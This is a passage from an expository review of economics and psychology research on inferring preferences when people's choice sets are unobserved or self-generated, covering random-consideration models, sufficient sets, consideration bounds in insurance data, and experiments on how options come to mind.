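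In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested the model in an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. They controlled the menus and used every possible one. They also included a default option that was worse than the others but took no effort to consider. People had to solve a simple task to understand the other options, and the researchers varied its difficulty while keeping the menu fixed.

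They allowed people's preferences to differ and still rejected Manzini and Mariotti's model when the task was easy or of medium difficulty, though not when it was hard. They did not reject a more flexible model at any level of difficulty. In that model, noticing one option can make a person more or less likely to notice another. This doesn't confirm the flexible model, but it suggests that assuming people notice each option independently is too simple even in a controlled experiment.

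When the researchers tested the hard and easy versions separately, a random utility model with full attention fitted the choices in each. But the two fits required different preferences, even though the same people faced the same options. An analyst with data from only one version would have had no evidence that the model was wrong. Using the more flexible model, Aguiar and colleagues estimated that limited attention led about 24% of people to choose something other than their favourite when the task was hard, and about 4% when it was easy.

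### Revealed attention

Masatlioglu and colleagues reach a similar result for an agent who always makes the same choice from the same menu, so there are no probabilities to compare. They assume that if she isn't paying attention to an option, removing it doesn't change which options she pays attention to. They call a rule of attention with this property an attention filter.

A shopper who reads only the first page of search results satisfies the condition, because deleting a result from page three doesn't change page one. So does someone who doesn't know about an option, since she can't react to its removal. The condition can also hold for a person who deliberately ignores options that aren't worth inspecting.

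Suppose a diner chooses soup from a menu of soup, pasta and curry. When the restaurant runs out of pasta, she orders curry. On the standard theory this is irrational, because she chose soup when curry was also available. Under the attention-filter assumption, her switch reveals that she prefers soup to pasta. If she had been ignoring the pasta, removing it would not have changed which dishes she considered, and she would still have ordered soup. So she must have considered the pasta and chosen soup instead.

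Her ranking of curry remains open, even if she also picks soup over pasta and pasta over curry when the restaurant offers only those pairs. She may like curry best but overlook it whenever pasta is on the menu. Or she may like it least and order it only because she overlooks soup when soup and curry are the only choices. Masatlioglu and colleagues count a preference as revealed only if every ranking that fits her choices agrees on it. They prove that the only such preferences are those that follow from reversals like the one above, directly or by chaining several together.

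Chaining corrects the mistake in their supermarket example, where Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranked y above x for a customer who preferred x but walked down only the first aisle. In the full example, the shop also sells z and t, each aisle holds two products, and y and z go in the first aisle whenever the shop has them. When all four are in stock, she buys z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she buys x, so she must prefer z to y. When z sells out too, t takes its place and she buys t, so she must prefer x to z. Together, these imply that she prefers x to y.

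The method reveals nothing about the preferences of an agent whose choices are perfectly consistent, because it relies on reversals. Manzini and Mariotti point out that data on how often an agent chooses each option can sometimes reveal preferences when fixed choices can't. If the diner's attention varied from day to day in the way their model assumes, the restaurant could take curry off the full menu and see whether she orders soup more often. An increase would show that she prefers curry to soup, and no change would show that she prefers soup.

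### Why the observer must know the menu

Both methods compare what an agent does before and after an option disappears, so the observer has to know which options were feasible each time. Suppose the observer removes pasta from the menu without realising that the kitchen has also run out of soup. The diner switches from soup to curry, and the observer concludes that she prefers soup to pasta. But she would have switched whatever she thought of pasta, because there was no soup.

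Self-generated options make the comparison harder. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a woman would rather watch a film or call a friend, and compares evenings when the cinema is open with evenings when it is closed. If she calls her friend more often when it is closed, Manzini and Mariotti's model implies that she prefers the film. But she may set off for the cinema anyway unless she knows it is closed, and telling her could change which options she thinks of. The news might remind her of a friend who loves films and prompt a call she wouldn't otherwise have thought of making. This changes the probability that she thinks of calling, which Manzini and Mariotti's result requires to stay fixed. If she hadn't been thinking of the cinema, it also violates the attention-filter condition.

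The observer can also remove only the options he has thought of. He may close the cinema and the café without learning that her main alternative to the phone call was working on an unfinished manuscript. It is also unclear what would count as taking nothing. An evening on the sofa might mean that no idea came to her, or it might be exactly what she wanted. And if nothing comes to mind at first, she may keep thinking, drawing repeatedly on the same memories and habits until something does.

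## Methods that recover preferences without seeing the choice set

Removing options one at a time can reveal an agent's ranking, but few observers are able to do this. Econometricians usually have a record of what people bought and at what prices, and a long list of products they might have considered. Several methods estimate preferences from such records, each by making an assumption about how the unobserved choice sets were formed. Some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

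### Modelling what people notice

The most direct approach is to model how choice sets form and estimate that model together with tastes. Crawford and colleagues call this "integrating over" the unobserved sets, because the analyst averages over them as in Manski's formula. There are too many unknowns to estimate from sales data alone, so the analyst usually looks for a variable that changes what people notice but not what they like, or the reverse. The assumption that the variable affects only one of the two is called an exclusion restriction.

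Suppose the customer who always notices jam A buys jam B on a third of her visits, and an advertising campaign for B raises that share to a half. If advertising affects only her attention, the probability that she picks B when she sees both jams is the same before and after. That probability must be at least 1/2, because noticing B on every visit would lead her to buy it at least as often as she does now. So she likes B at least as much as A, and before the campaign she noticed it on at most two-thirds of her visits. This rules out the explanation that she saw both jams all along and preferred A.

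A variable that affects only taste can settle the rest. If the shop cuts B's price so far that she buys it whenever she notices it, the share of visits on which she buys B equals the probability that she notices it. Suppose that share is 1/2 without the campaign. At the normal price she bought B on a third of her visits, so she must have chosen it on two-thirds of the visits when she noticed it. Smaller price cuts are enough if the analyst assumes a formula, such as the logit, for how sales approach their ceiling as the price falls.

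Both inferences depend on the restriction. If the campaign also made B seem tastier, she may have noticed both jams from the start and come to like B more. A price cut marked with a bright sticker may make shoppers more likely to notice a jam as well as more willing to buy it.

The best-known application is Goeree's 2008 study of personal computers. She assumed that media advertising affects which computers consumers know about but not how much they like them, and that a computer's features affect liking but not awareness. Her data covered more than 2,100 products. She could not list every possible choice set, because ten products already form 1,023 and each additional product roughly doubles the number. She therefore assumed that a consumer's awareness of one computer is independent of their awareness of any other, modeled each probability of awareness with a logit formula, and used those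 probabilities to simulate choice sets. According to Crawford and colleagues, she found consumers less sensitive to price than a model with full information implied.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Aguiar and colleagues rejected it in their online experiment, except when the task was hard. Crawford and colleagues add that a logit formula for awareness never gives a probability of zero. The model therefore assigns some probability to choice sets that a person could not have had, such as one containing a computer that her shop didn't stock, which can bias the estimated tastes.

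Other exclusion restrictions are also debatable. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a study of English hospitals which assumed that distance affects which hospitals a doctor offers but not the patient's preferences among them. Patients might, however, prefer a shorter journey. Where possible, researchers instead collect direct evidence on choice sets, such as surveys of which coffee brands people know, the browsing histories of online book buyers, or periodic inventories of vending machines.

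### Making the unseen options cancel

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2017), in *Preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity using sufficient sets*, use a person's own purchases to construct a set that must lie inside her true choice set, which they call a sufficient set. This lets them avoid modelling attention. The idea builds on a method that Gary Chamberlain published in 1980 for a different purpose, removing fixed differences in taste between people.

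Suppose a customer buys chocolate bar a one week and bar b the next. She compared the same bars both weeks, but we don't know which others she compared. Write v_a1 for the utility of a in week 1, apart from the taste shock, and so on, and let S1 and S2 be the sums of exp(v) over everything in her choice set in each week. The logit formula gives

P(a, then b) = exp(v_a1)/S1 × exp(v_b2)/S2

P(b, then a) = exp(v_b1)/S1 × exp(v_a2)/S2

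The unseen bars appear only in S1 and S2, and both orders have the same S1 and S2. Given that she bought each bar once, the probability that she bought a first is therefore

exp(v_a1 + v_b2) / (exp(v_a1 + v_b2) + exp(v_b1 + v_a2))

The hidden choice set has disappeared because, under IIA, the odds between a and b don't depend on the other bars. We can therefore learn about those odds without knowing what the other bars were.

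Suppose bar a cost 50p in week 1 and 80p in week 2, while bar b stayed at 60p. If, among customers who bought a one week and b the other, 73% bought a in week 1, the log odds are about 1. A 30p saving is then worth about one unit of utility, whatever other options these customers were comparing.

The calculation works only if the customer could have bought b first and then a. If the shop had no b in week 1, she could only have bought the bars in the order she did, and we can't learn anything about her tastes from that order. For people whose choice sets grow as they discover new products, Crawford and colleagues propose a weaker version, which assumes only that everything a person has bought stays in her choice set. The sufficient set for each week then contains that week's purchase and all earlier ones.

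Comparing the two orders shows how customers respond to prices but not whether they like a more than b at equal prices. A constant liking for a raises the probability of both orders by the same factor, so it cancels, as do the unseen bars. To recover it, Crawford and colleagues suggest treating a customer as if, on every visit, she had chosen among all the bars she ever bought. With short histories, this can give a very wrong estimate. Suppose customers compare only a and b, prices never change, and they pick a three times out of four. After two visits, a customer who bought a both times has only a in her sufficient set and drops out of the calculation. The customers with both bars in their sets bought each bar once, so the analyst concludes that they like the bars equally.

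The procedure violates McFadden's positive conditioning property because it can never produce the set {*a*, *b*} for someone who bought *a* twice. Longer histories reduce the error. After ten visits, the estimated difference in utility would be about 1.02, compared with a true value of 1.10.

Sufficient sets worked well in the simulations described earlier, in which 30% of people lacked one of the five options. Three versions of the method missed the true weight on the measured attribute by 0.6% to 1.2%. When the same 30% had two options, the ordinary logit model missed the weight by 57%, while the sufficient-set method missed it by at most 0.7%. But each simulated person kept the same choice set through all ten choices, as the method requires, and no option had a fixed advantage apart from the measured attribute.

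Crawford and colleagues then applied the method to chocolate that 532 British women bought for immediate consumption between 2009 and 2014. The data cover 130,304 occasions on which a woman bought a snack of some kind. More than 100 chocolate products were on the market at any time, and few people would have considered them all at a corner shop. The researchers estimated each woman's sensitivity to price four times, with different assumptions about what she had compared:

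| Assumed to be in her choice set | Average price coefficient | Average advertising coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sold in that type of shop | −1.78 | 0.168 |
| Everything she had bought before | −0.92 | 0.054 |
| Her purchases of the past 12 months | −0.64 | 0.033 |
| Her purchases of the past 11 months | −0.62 | 0.031 |

If each woman is assumed to have compared everything in the shop, the estimates imply that a typical increase in her exposure to a brand's advertising made one of its bars worth 52p more to her, when the average bar cost 58p. The figure falls to 28p when her options are inferred from her purchases over the past 12 months. One plausible reason is that advertising brings bars to people's attention, and an analyst who assumes they had already noticed every bar will mistake this for a change in taste. Advertising has less of this effect on bars a woman has bought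 recently, because she is more likely to notice them anyway.

The smaller sets are an improvement, but they may still be too large. If two sufficient sets both lie inside the true choice set, their estimates should agree apart from sampling error. For 83% of the women, the price coefficients from the first two rows differed significantly at the 1% level. The coefficients from the last two rows also differed significantly at that level for 42% of the women, even though the sets differ by only a month of purchases. Perhaps some women had stopped considering a bar they bought eleven months earlier. The test also assumes that each woman's tastes follow the logit formula, so violations of IIA among similar bars could produce the same differences.

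The method also excludes anyone who always buys the same thing. A woman who bought only KitKats for five years may strongly prefer them or may never look at the rest of the shelf, but her sufficient set contains only KitKats in either case.

The method also cannot predict exactly what people will buy, since that depends on the whole choice set, but it can give a range. In the earlier example of three jams with utilities 2, 1 and 0, an analyst who knows only that the customer compares at least the first two can infer that the customer buys the first between 67% and 73% of the time.

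### Bounds from the number of options compared

Barseghyan and colleagues ask what an analyst can infer from choice data if they assume only that everyone compared at least some minimum number of options. The method allows choice sets to depend on preferences in any way.

Suppose a shop sells five jams and every customer compares at least three. A customer would buy her fourth favourite only if she had missed the three she liked better, but then she could have compared at most two. So every customer buys one of her top three. In general, if there are N feasible options and the agent compares at least m of them, the chosen option is one of the agent's N − m + 1 favourites.

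This limits how preferences can vary across the population. For any group K of options,

P(choice is in K) ≤ P(K contains at least one of the agent's N − m + 1 favourites)

Suppose there are three jams and every customer considers at least two of them. Then nobody buys her least favourite, so if 20% of customers buy jam C, it is the least favourite of at most 80%. The analyst keeps every distribution of preferences that satisfies all such inequalities. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the data can't narrow this set further without more assumptions. If customers may have considered only one jam, the inequalities don't rule out any distribution.

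The researchers applied the method to 111,890 American households buying car insurance against collisions. Each household chose a deductible, the part of any damage it would pay itself, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. A lower deductible costs more, so the choice is evidence about how much the household dislikes risk. The researchers assumed that each household maximised expected utility and that it compared at least three of the five deductibles.

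A 10% chance of losing $1,000 costs $100 on average. The estimates imply that a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 on top of that $100 to eliminate the risk. The data are also consistent with at least a quarter of households being practically indifferent to risk.

The same paper shows how much the range narrows under more detailed models of attention. If households draw their choice sets at random, with all sets of a given size equally likely, the range shrinks to $115–$117. If each deductible has its own probability of being noticed, the range is $211–$216. An analyst who fitted only one of these models would report a precise answer, but most of that precision would come from the assumption about attention. The wider bounds show that the first model is inconsistent with the data.

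To learn about the choice sets themselves, Barseghyan and colleagues also assume that the number of deductibles a household compares is independent of its risk aversion. They then find that at least 76% of households did not compare all five deductibles, and at least 11% left out two.

Much of the evidence comes from households that chose the $200 deductible. The company charged as much to lower a deductible from $250 to $200 as from $200 to $100. A household that thinks the first reduction is worth the money should want the second even more, because it buys twice as much extra cover for the same price. At plausible levels of risk aversion, $200 is therefore almost never the best choice. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 (1.1%) and $250 (13.7%) combined. This makes sense if many of those households never considered one of the neighbouring deductibles, perhaps because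 the sales agent didn't mention it. Standard logit, mixed logit and probit models that assume every household considers every deductible can't produce this pattern.

A household might instead have looked at all five deductibles and picked the second-lowest as a sensible-sounding compromise. The finding that limited choice sets are needed to explain households' deductibles depends on the assumption that households maximise expected utility. The bounds on risk aversion are also sensitive to random variation in taste. When the researchers added taste shocks with a standard deviation of half the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out a population entirely indifferent to risk.

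### Lopsided responses to price changes

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that customers who stay with a supplier without looking at its rivals detectably change how market shares respond to prices. Barseghyan and colleagues describe two versions of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's model. In the simpler one, a customer considers either her current plan alone or every plan on the market.

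Suppose a small increase in the price of the current plan raises a rival's share by 3 percentage points, while an equal increase in the rival's price raises the current plan's share by only 1 point. If everyone compared all the plans, the two effects would be equal under the logit model, because both are proportional to the product of the two plans' shares.

The difference comes from people who weren't looking. When the rival raises its price, only customers who were already comparing plans respond. When the current plan raises its price, those customers respond just as strongly, but the increase also prompts others to start comparing, and some of them switch. Let m be the probability that a customer compares all the plans, and p the probability that she picks the rival when she does. The rival's share is m × p, and the extra switching is p times the change in m. Dividing one by the other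 gives

proportional change in m = (difference between the two effects) / (rival's share)

If the rival's share is 20%, the price increase made customers 2/20, or 10%, more likely to compare. The analyst learns how attention changed without observing any choice sets.

This gives changes in attention but not its level, because a 10% increase could be a rise from 20% to 22% or from 80% to 88%. To find the level, the analyst needs prices to vary so widely that at some prices almost everyone looks. The argument also requires that a rival's price doesn't prompt anyone to compare, though an advertised discount easily could, and that attention is independent of taste after the analyst controls for what he can measure. When the people who care most about price are also the most likely to shop around, the two effects are harder to separate.

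Abaluck and Adams-Prassl used their approach to study how older Americans choose prescription drug plans under Medicare. They limited the analysis to 17 plans to keep the computation manageable, according to Barseghyan and colleagues. Even 17 plans can form 131,071 choice sets.

### When cautious people notice safer options

Most of these methods assume that people with different tastes are equally likely to notice a given option. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, relax this assumption for choices that depend on a single trait, such as risk aversion. They require preferences to have a single-crossing property, meaning that for any two options, everyone below some level of the trait prefers one and everyone above it prefers the other. Insurance fits this well because if a household is cautious enough to prefer a low deductible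 to a high one at given prices, every more cautious household with the same claim risk does too.

The first case is a market with two deductibles in which attention doesn't depend on risk aversion. A household prefers the low deductible if its risk aversion is above a cutoff, which the analyst can calculate from the prices. This cutoff rises as insurance becomes more expensive. If the share of households with the high deductible rises from 10% to 70% as prices go from very low to very high, the 10% who take it even when extra cover is almost free must have considered nothing else. The 30% who keep the low deductible at any price considered only that one, and the remaining 60% compared both.

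How the share rises also shows the distribution of risk aversion. If the share has reached 40% at a given cutoff, then half of the households that compared both deductibles are less risk-averse than that cutoff. Because attention doesn't depend on risk aversion in this example, half of all households are also below the cutoff.

Suppose cautious households are more likely to consider the low deductible. If the share barely rises while the cutoff passes through some range of caution, there may be few households in that range, or many, few of whom compared both deductibles. The analyst can again recover only the product of how common a level of caution is and how likely households at that level are to compare both deductibles. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the analyst can still separate the two by restricting how attention varies with caution, for example by letting it shift proportionally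 from riskier options to safer ones. When each option's price varies separately, they can allow almost any relationship between attention and caution.

They estimated such models from households' deductibles for collision, other car damage and home insurance. Households with no risk aversion considered each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely cautious households did, and 11% less often than households in the middle. In their model where attention doesn't depend on caution, households were strongly risk-averse on average but considered low levels of cover more often than high ones. This is consistent with the collision study, which had shown that mild risk aversion could be enough to explain people's deductibles, because that study's bounds also allowed strong risk aversion. Distinguishing between the two requires a more specific model of attention.

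### Choice sets assigned according to taste

Sometimes the analyst knows exactly which options people saw, but the options were tailored to the people who saw them. For example, a travel website shows beach hotels to people who have booked beach holidays before. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021), Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call the resulting problem choice set confounding.

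Suppose half of a website's users are beach lovers, who pick a beach hotel over a city hotel 80% of the time, and half are city lovers, who pick it 20% of the time, so the two hotels are equally popular overall. The site shows this pair to 90% of the beach lovers but only 10% of the city lovers. Nine in ten of the people who see the pair are therefore beach lovers, and 74% of those who see it pick the beach hotel. An analyst who assumes they are typical will conclude that the site's users prefer the beach hotel by almost three to one.

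If he can tell the two groups apart, say from past bookings, he can correct this with inverse probability weighting, a standard tool of causal inference. He weights each choice by 1 divided by the chance that someone of that type would see that choice set, so each beach lover counts 1/0.9 times and each city lover 1/0.1 times. The weighted groups are the same size, and the beach hotel's share returns to 50%. He could also estimate preferences separately for each group, which would give the 80% and the 20% directly.

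Both corrections require that, within each group, the website's selection is unrelated to taste. If the site also uses data the analyst lacks, such as which users looked up the weather in Spain that morning, some of the bias remains. Weighting also fails if the site never shows the pair to city lovers, because then there are no choices to count more heavily. The analyst also needs to know the choice sets, so this method can complement the others but not replace them.

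### Options that nobody supplied

These methods were designed for people choosing among products on shelves or plans on a market. They may work differently when a woman thinks of her own ways to spend a free evening.

The assumption of a stable choice set is hard to defend here. An agent might watch a film one Friday and call a friend the next. For the unseen options to cancel, an observer must assume that she thought of both activities on both Fridays and could have done them in the other order. But she may not have thought of calling the friend on the first Friday. The weaker assumption that past choices stay in the choice set isn't much safer, because having called the friend before means that she can think of it again, not that she does so every Friday. The chocolate study suggests that people can stop considering products they once bought, even when those products are in front of them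 in the shop.

The sufficient-set method has one advantage for self-generated options, because the observer uses only the things the agent did and needs no list of everything she could have done. Methods that average over possible choice sets need such a list, and so do the bounds. Even with a list, the bounds can be uninformative. If an observer listed 1,000 ways to spend an evening and knew only that she compared at least three, he could conclude only that her choice was among her 998 favourites. In simulations with 101 options, Barseghyan and colleagues found that the bounds became much less informative as the minimum number compared fell from 90 to 10.

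The single-crossing approach allows attention to depend on taste, as it probably does when people think of their own options. But it requires options that can be ordered by a single trait of the chooser, as deductibles can be by risk aversion. It therefore doesn't apply to options like films, phone calls and unfinished manuscripts, which have no such order.

An exclusion restriction is more promising, because an observer can create one by reminding people of an option at random. Suppose the woman visits a museum on 10% of evenings without a reminder and on 40% of evenings when the observer sends her a message mentioning it. If the message always makes her consider the museum, doesn't make it more appealing and doesn't change which other options she considers, then she chooses the museum 40% of the time when someone else prompts her to consider it.

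That still doesn't explain the ordinary evenings. If the museum comes to mind regardless of her mood, she must think of it on a quarter of those evenings and go 40% of the time when she does. But if she thinks of it only when she is in the mood for paintings, she may think of it on 10% of evenings and go every time. Both accounts fit the visits with and without reminders. Choosing between them requires evidence about how options come to mind, including whether people are more likely to think of the ones they value.

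## How people generate the options they choose among

To find out how often a museum visit occurs to someone unprompted, an observer has to study what happens before that person chooses. Psychologists do this by giving people a problem without listing any options and recording what they think of. There is fairly little research on this. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, noted that models of search dealt with when a person should stop looking and take the best option found so far, but could not explain where new options came from.

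### What counts as generating an option

Researchers have used the word "option" for different things. Kalis and colleagues cite a study of police officers in which "I think the suspect has a gun" counted as an option, and research on basketball in which the options were throws that differed in speed, angle and spin. To make results easier to compare, they reserve the word for candidate actions in the agent's mind, and define option generation as forming such candidates.

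An option is something the agent is considering but hasn't settled on. If a man already intends to lose weight, losing weight is his goal. Dieting, daily exercise and cosmetic surgery are options if he is considering them, even if he finds one of them unappealing. Once he decides to diet, the steps he intends to take form a plan.

Options can come to mind without deliberate search. But Kalis and colleagues exclude fully automatic behaviour from their account, such as reading a word that comes into view, because it involves no decision. An observer who treats such behaviour as a choice will infer a preference even though the person compared no options.

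Situations also differ in how clear the goal is. A chess player looking for a move knows what she is trying to achieve, but someone whose plans for the day have just fallen through must also work out what she wants. Most experiments resemble the chess problem, largely because tight constraints give the researcher more control. What we know about how people generate options when their goals are unclear therefore comes mostly from tasks with clear goals.

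### How much people miss

Gettys (1983), in *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes*, describes a programme at the University of Oklahoma that ran 18 experiments on how people think up possible actions and foresee their outcomes. According to another report from the group, *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, college students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering. In one experiment, substantial cash incentives did not improve the number or quality of their ideas.

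Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987), in *An evaluation of human act generation performance*, tested how well people generate options for problems such as a shortage of parking on a campus and a friend with little money who needed somewhere to live. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, report that participants usually thought of at least some good options but fell well short of the best possible performance, even with ample time or a reward for better ideas.

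Lack of effort therefore doesn't seem to explain the gaps, and an observer can't assume that someone who was trying hard considered a missing option and rejected it. Whether a missing idea counts as a failure also depends on whose values define a good option. A student who never proposes higher parking charges may have overlooked them, or she may oppose them because she drives to campus every day.

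### First ideas in chess and handball

People's first ideas are often among their best. In 1995, Klein and colleagues asked chess players to generate possible moves. According to a summary by Del Missier and colleagues, players usually found some good moves, and the quality of their ideas tended to decline as they went on. Even experienced players missed some of the best moves. Chess suits this research because researchers can use the rated quality of moves to analyse fast and slow decisions, as Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) point out in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*

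*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) proposes that people facing a familiar but loosely defined task generate only a few options and tend to pick one of the earliest. The experiment tested this on handball players, who had to decide quickly how to continue an attack. The options they thought of earlier tended to be better. Players who generated more options had worse options on average, and their final choices were poorer and less consistent.

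That doesn't prove that thinking of more options made anyone play worse, since less skilled players may have needed to search longer. Del Missier and colleagues also cite later work by Ward and colleagues with contrasting findings. But Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues found the same ordering in *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, where they tested 73 children aged 6 to 13 on a football task in four waves. The children generated only a few options, with the better ones first.

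If a player takes her first idea without considering another, her choice doesn't reveal a comparison between options. It may still reveal something about her values if good ideas come to her first. In sport, that may happen because years of practice have taught her which move usually works in a given position, but someone deciding how to spend an unexpected free evening may have no such training.

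### Memory and invention

Del Missier and colleagues studied whether people retrieve options from memory or invent them. They gave 141 students six minutes each on three problems: parking in a city centre, raising money for a children's charity, and saving energy at home. The students wrote down as many options as they could and then picked the best. They also took tests of memory, attention, intelligence and verbal fluency, and an "alternative uses" test in which they listed as many uses as they could for a brick, a staple and a tyre.

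Del Missier and colleagues conclude that people generate options using some process of invention beyond basic retrieval from memory. If retrieval were the main process, students with better memories should have produced more options. But the cognitive and verbal tests, together with knowledge and experience of the problem, explained only 6% of the variation in the number of parking ideas, 5% for fundraising and 16% for energy saving. Adding the alternative-uses score raised these figures to 26%, 19% and 32%.

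The alternative-uses test closely resembles the task it predicts, which could explain part of its success. The researchers tried to guard against this by first controlling for scores on tests in which students listed animals, fruits or words beginning with a given letter. But those tests don't require ideas about what to do with anything, so the resemblance could still explain part of the result.

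The balance between memory and invention probably depends on the situation. Knowledge and experience mattered more for energy saving, the most familiar of the three problems. *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* (Schweizer, Schmalenberger and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which people generated more options in familiar everyday situations, and people with better long-term memory generated more overall.

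In Del Missier's study, some students produced only two valid options for a problem, while others produced six or seven times as many. Students who produced more options had a better best option on two of the three problems, but the average quality of their other options was lower on two problems. The number of options a student produced did not correlate significantly with the quality of the final choice, perhaps because these effects partly offset each other.

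### General value and present value

Schweizer and colleagues suggest that someone on the first day of a holiday on a tropical island will think of relaxing, playing sport or visiting cultural sites depending on what she prefers. Their experiment didn't test this, but another group has studied how values affect what comes to mind.

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues distinguish two values that an option can have for the same person. Its general value is how good it has been on average across many past situations. Its present value is how good it would be now, given what the person knows about the circumstances. Steak may have a high general value for a cook who has always enjoyed it, but a low present value when tonight's guest is a vegetarian. She can recall the general value almost effortlessly, but to work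 out the present value she has to think through what would happen if she served it.

Morris and colleagues propose that people use general value to bring a few candidates to mind and present value to choose among them. They simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, in which evaluating an action takes one unit and performing it takes 25. An agent that evaluates every action has time to perform the best one only once, while an agent that relies on general value alone can act 41 times but will often act badly. The agents did best by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the highest general value, unless general and present value matched perfectly, which made evaluation unnecessary.

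The researchers then ran nine experiments and analysed data from 3,972 people. In the first, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every food that had come to mind and rated each one on how much they generally liked it and how well it suited the restrictions.

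Of the foods people listed, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it, while 49% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 33% below it. But of the foods they chose, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below it. General liking had no clear effect on which of the listed foods a person chose.

Two similar experiments gave much the same results. In all three, general value predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as present value did. The third experiment also asked people how often they ate each food. Their answers were a much weaker predictor than general value, so people weren't simply thinking of the foods they ate most.

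The food experiments share a weakness because nobody knows all the dishes a participant could have thought of. If people know more dishes they like than dislike, even random recall will produce mostly liked ones. Morris and colleagues therefore devised a task with a known list, the twelve months of the year. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, knowing that the points no longer mattered. Finally, they said which months had come to mind.

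High-scoring months came to mind more often. In the first experiment, with 324 people, the estimates imply that the odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a 12-point month as for a 1-point month. A preregistered replication with 373 people found a smaller effect (one-tailed p = 0.023), and a third experiment with 326 people found an effect close to the first. The points had no detectable effect on which of the months that came to mind people then chose.

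The very worst months also came to mind more often than their low scores would suggest, perhaps because extremes are memorable. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half learned to associate the months with losses instead of gains. Value affected which months came to mind in the gains group, but the researchers detected no such effect in the losses group.

Morris and colleagues also asked people to name the dinner they would least like someone to cook for them. Among 387 people, liked foods came to mind when people searched for a bad dinner over six times as often as disliked foods did when people searched for a good one. A version with 395 people that used months instead of foods found an effect in the same direction, but it combined two rounds of data, only one of which was significant on its own. If general value were just another feature people could use to search their memories,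 they should have found bad dinners as easily as good ones.

These experiments don't establish how much present value also affects what comes to mind. It had a modest effect in the food studies, where people could search directly for something like "not chewy". The months task can't show how large the effect is, because October may come to mind for reasons unrelated to its third letter. People also find it hard to search their memory for words by third letter, so present value had little chance to affect which months they thought of.

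### Asking people what they considered

Morris and colleagues questioned people after they had chosen, so the questions wouldn't interfere with the decision. In a pilot study of 599 people, participants reported considering 3.7 foods on average, and an extra 20 seconds of thinking time added about 0.7. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the lists were complete. People may forget foods they dismissed at once. If they are more likely to remember foods they like, their lists will exaggerate the effect of general value. In the months task, participants only had to answer yes or no to each month, but they could still mistake a familiar high-scoring month for one they had considered.

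Recording ideas as they occur puts less strain on memory. Schweizer and colleagues gave 48 students 70 everyday situations, such as getting lost in a new city. The students had eight seconds to think of options silently, pressing a button for each, and another eight seconds to say them aloud. The two counts correlated at 0.62 on average, and students consistently pressed the button more often than they named an option. The researchers suggest that eight seconds may have been too short to name everything.

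But asking someone to report her ideas as they come may prompt her to look for more. Del Missier and colleagues went further by encouraging students to keep searching even when they thought they had run out. Their results show what people can generate in six minutes, which may be far more than they would normally compare. Someone who usually takes her first adequate idea will produce a long list that plays no part in her ordinary decisions.

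*Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies* (Raab and Johnson, 2007) reports a two-year study of handball players that used eye tracking, which doesn't depend on what players report. But a player may look at a teammate without considering a pass to her, and eye tracking can't identify options that aren't in view, such as most ways to spend an evening.

### What the options reveal about preferences

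If people typically compare two to four options, each choice ranks the chosen option above only one to three others. An observer can't easily find out what those others were by asking somebody else, because people generate such different options. Even the same person may think of more options when she has more time or knows the situation better.

Preferences estimated from choices among supplied options may not hold when people generate their own options. Kalis and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which choices among self-generated options differed from choices among supplied ones in both behaviour and brain activity.

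Value affects which options come to mind, which undermines the assumption that choice sets are independent of taste. For example, people who have enjoyed museums in the past will probably think of them more often. An observer who compares people but cannot measure this liking will confuse its effect on what they consider with its effect on what they choose.

The problem may be milder when he watches one woman over many evenings. Her general liking for museums changes slowly, so it can't explain why she thinks of one on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. If only general value mattered, her mood that evening wouldn't affect whether the museum came to mind. The food experiments suggest that this is partly true, since present value had a weaker effect than general value. But they varied dietary restrictions, not moods, so she may still think of the museum mainly when she is in the mood for paintings.

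The options that come to mind can be evidence of what a person valued in the past, but they can mislead an observer about what she values now. Suppose a woman cooking for a vegetarian friend thinks of steak, roast chicken and an omelette, and makes the omelette. An observer who sees only the meal may conclude that omelettes are her favourite. If he also knew that she had thought of steak, he would have some evidence that she generally likes it, even though she rejected it.

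He could still draw the wrong conclusion about the dishes she didn't think of. Perhaps a lentil curry would have been ideal, but it never occurred to her because she has rarely enjoyed one. Its absence is evidence about her past experience of curry, not evidence that she judged it less suitable than the omelette for tonight.

General and present value usually agree more than they did in these experiments, which the researchers designed to separate the two. In everyday life, the dishes that come to mind will more often be good choices for the evening. Even so, a dish coming to mind once may be weak evidence of preference, since points had only a modest effect on which months came to mind. Values learned over a lifetime may have a stronger effect than points learned in one session, but an observer would need to know how much stronger to infer preferences from what came to mind.

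## What can be inferred when the agent samples its own options

Suppose a woman can think of only two things to do on a free evening, seeing a film and visiting a museum, and she always prefers the museum. Each time she tries to think of something, the film comes to mind with probability 0.8 and the museum with probability 0.2, regardless of what she has already thought of. She tries n times and then picks the best option that came to mind.

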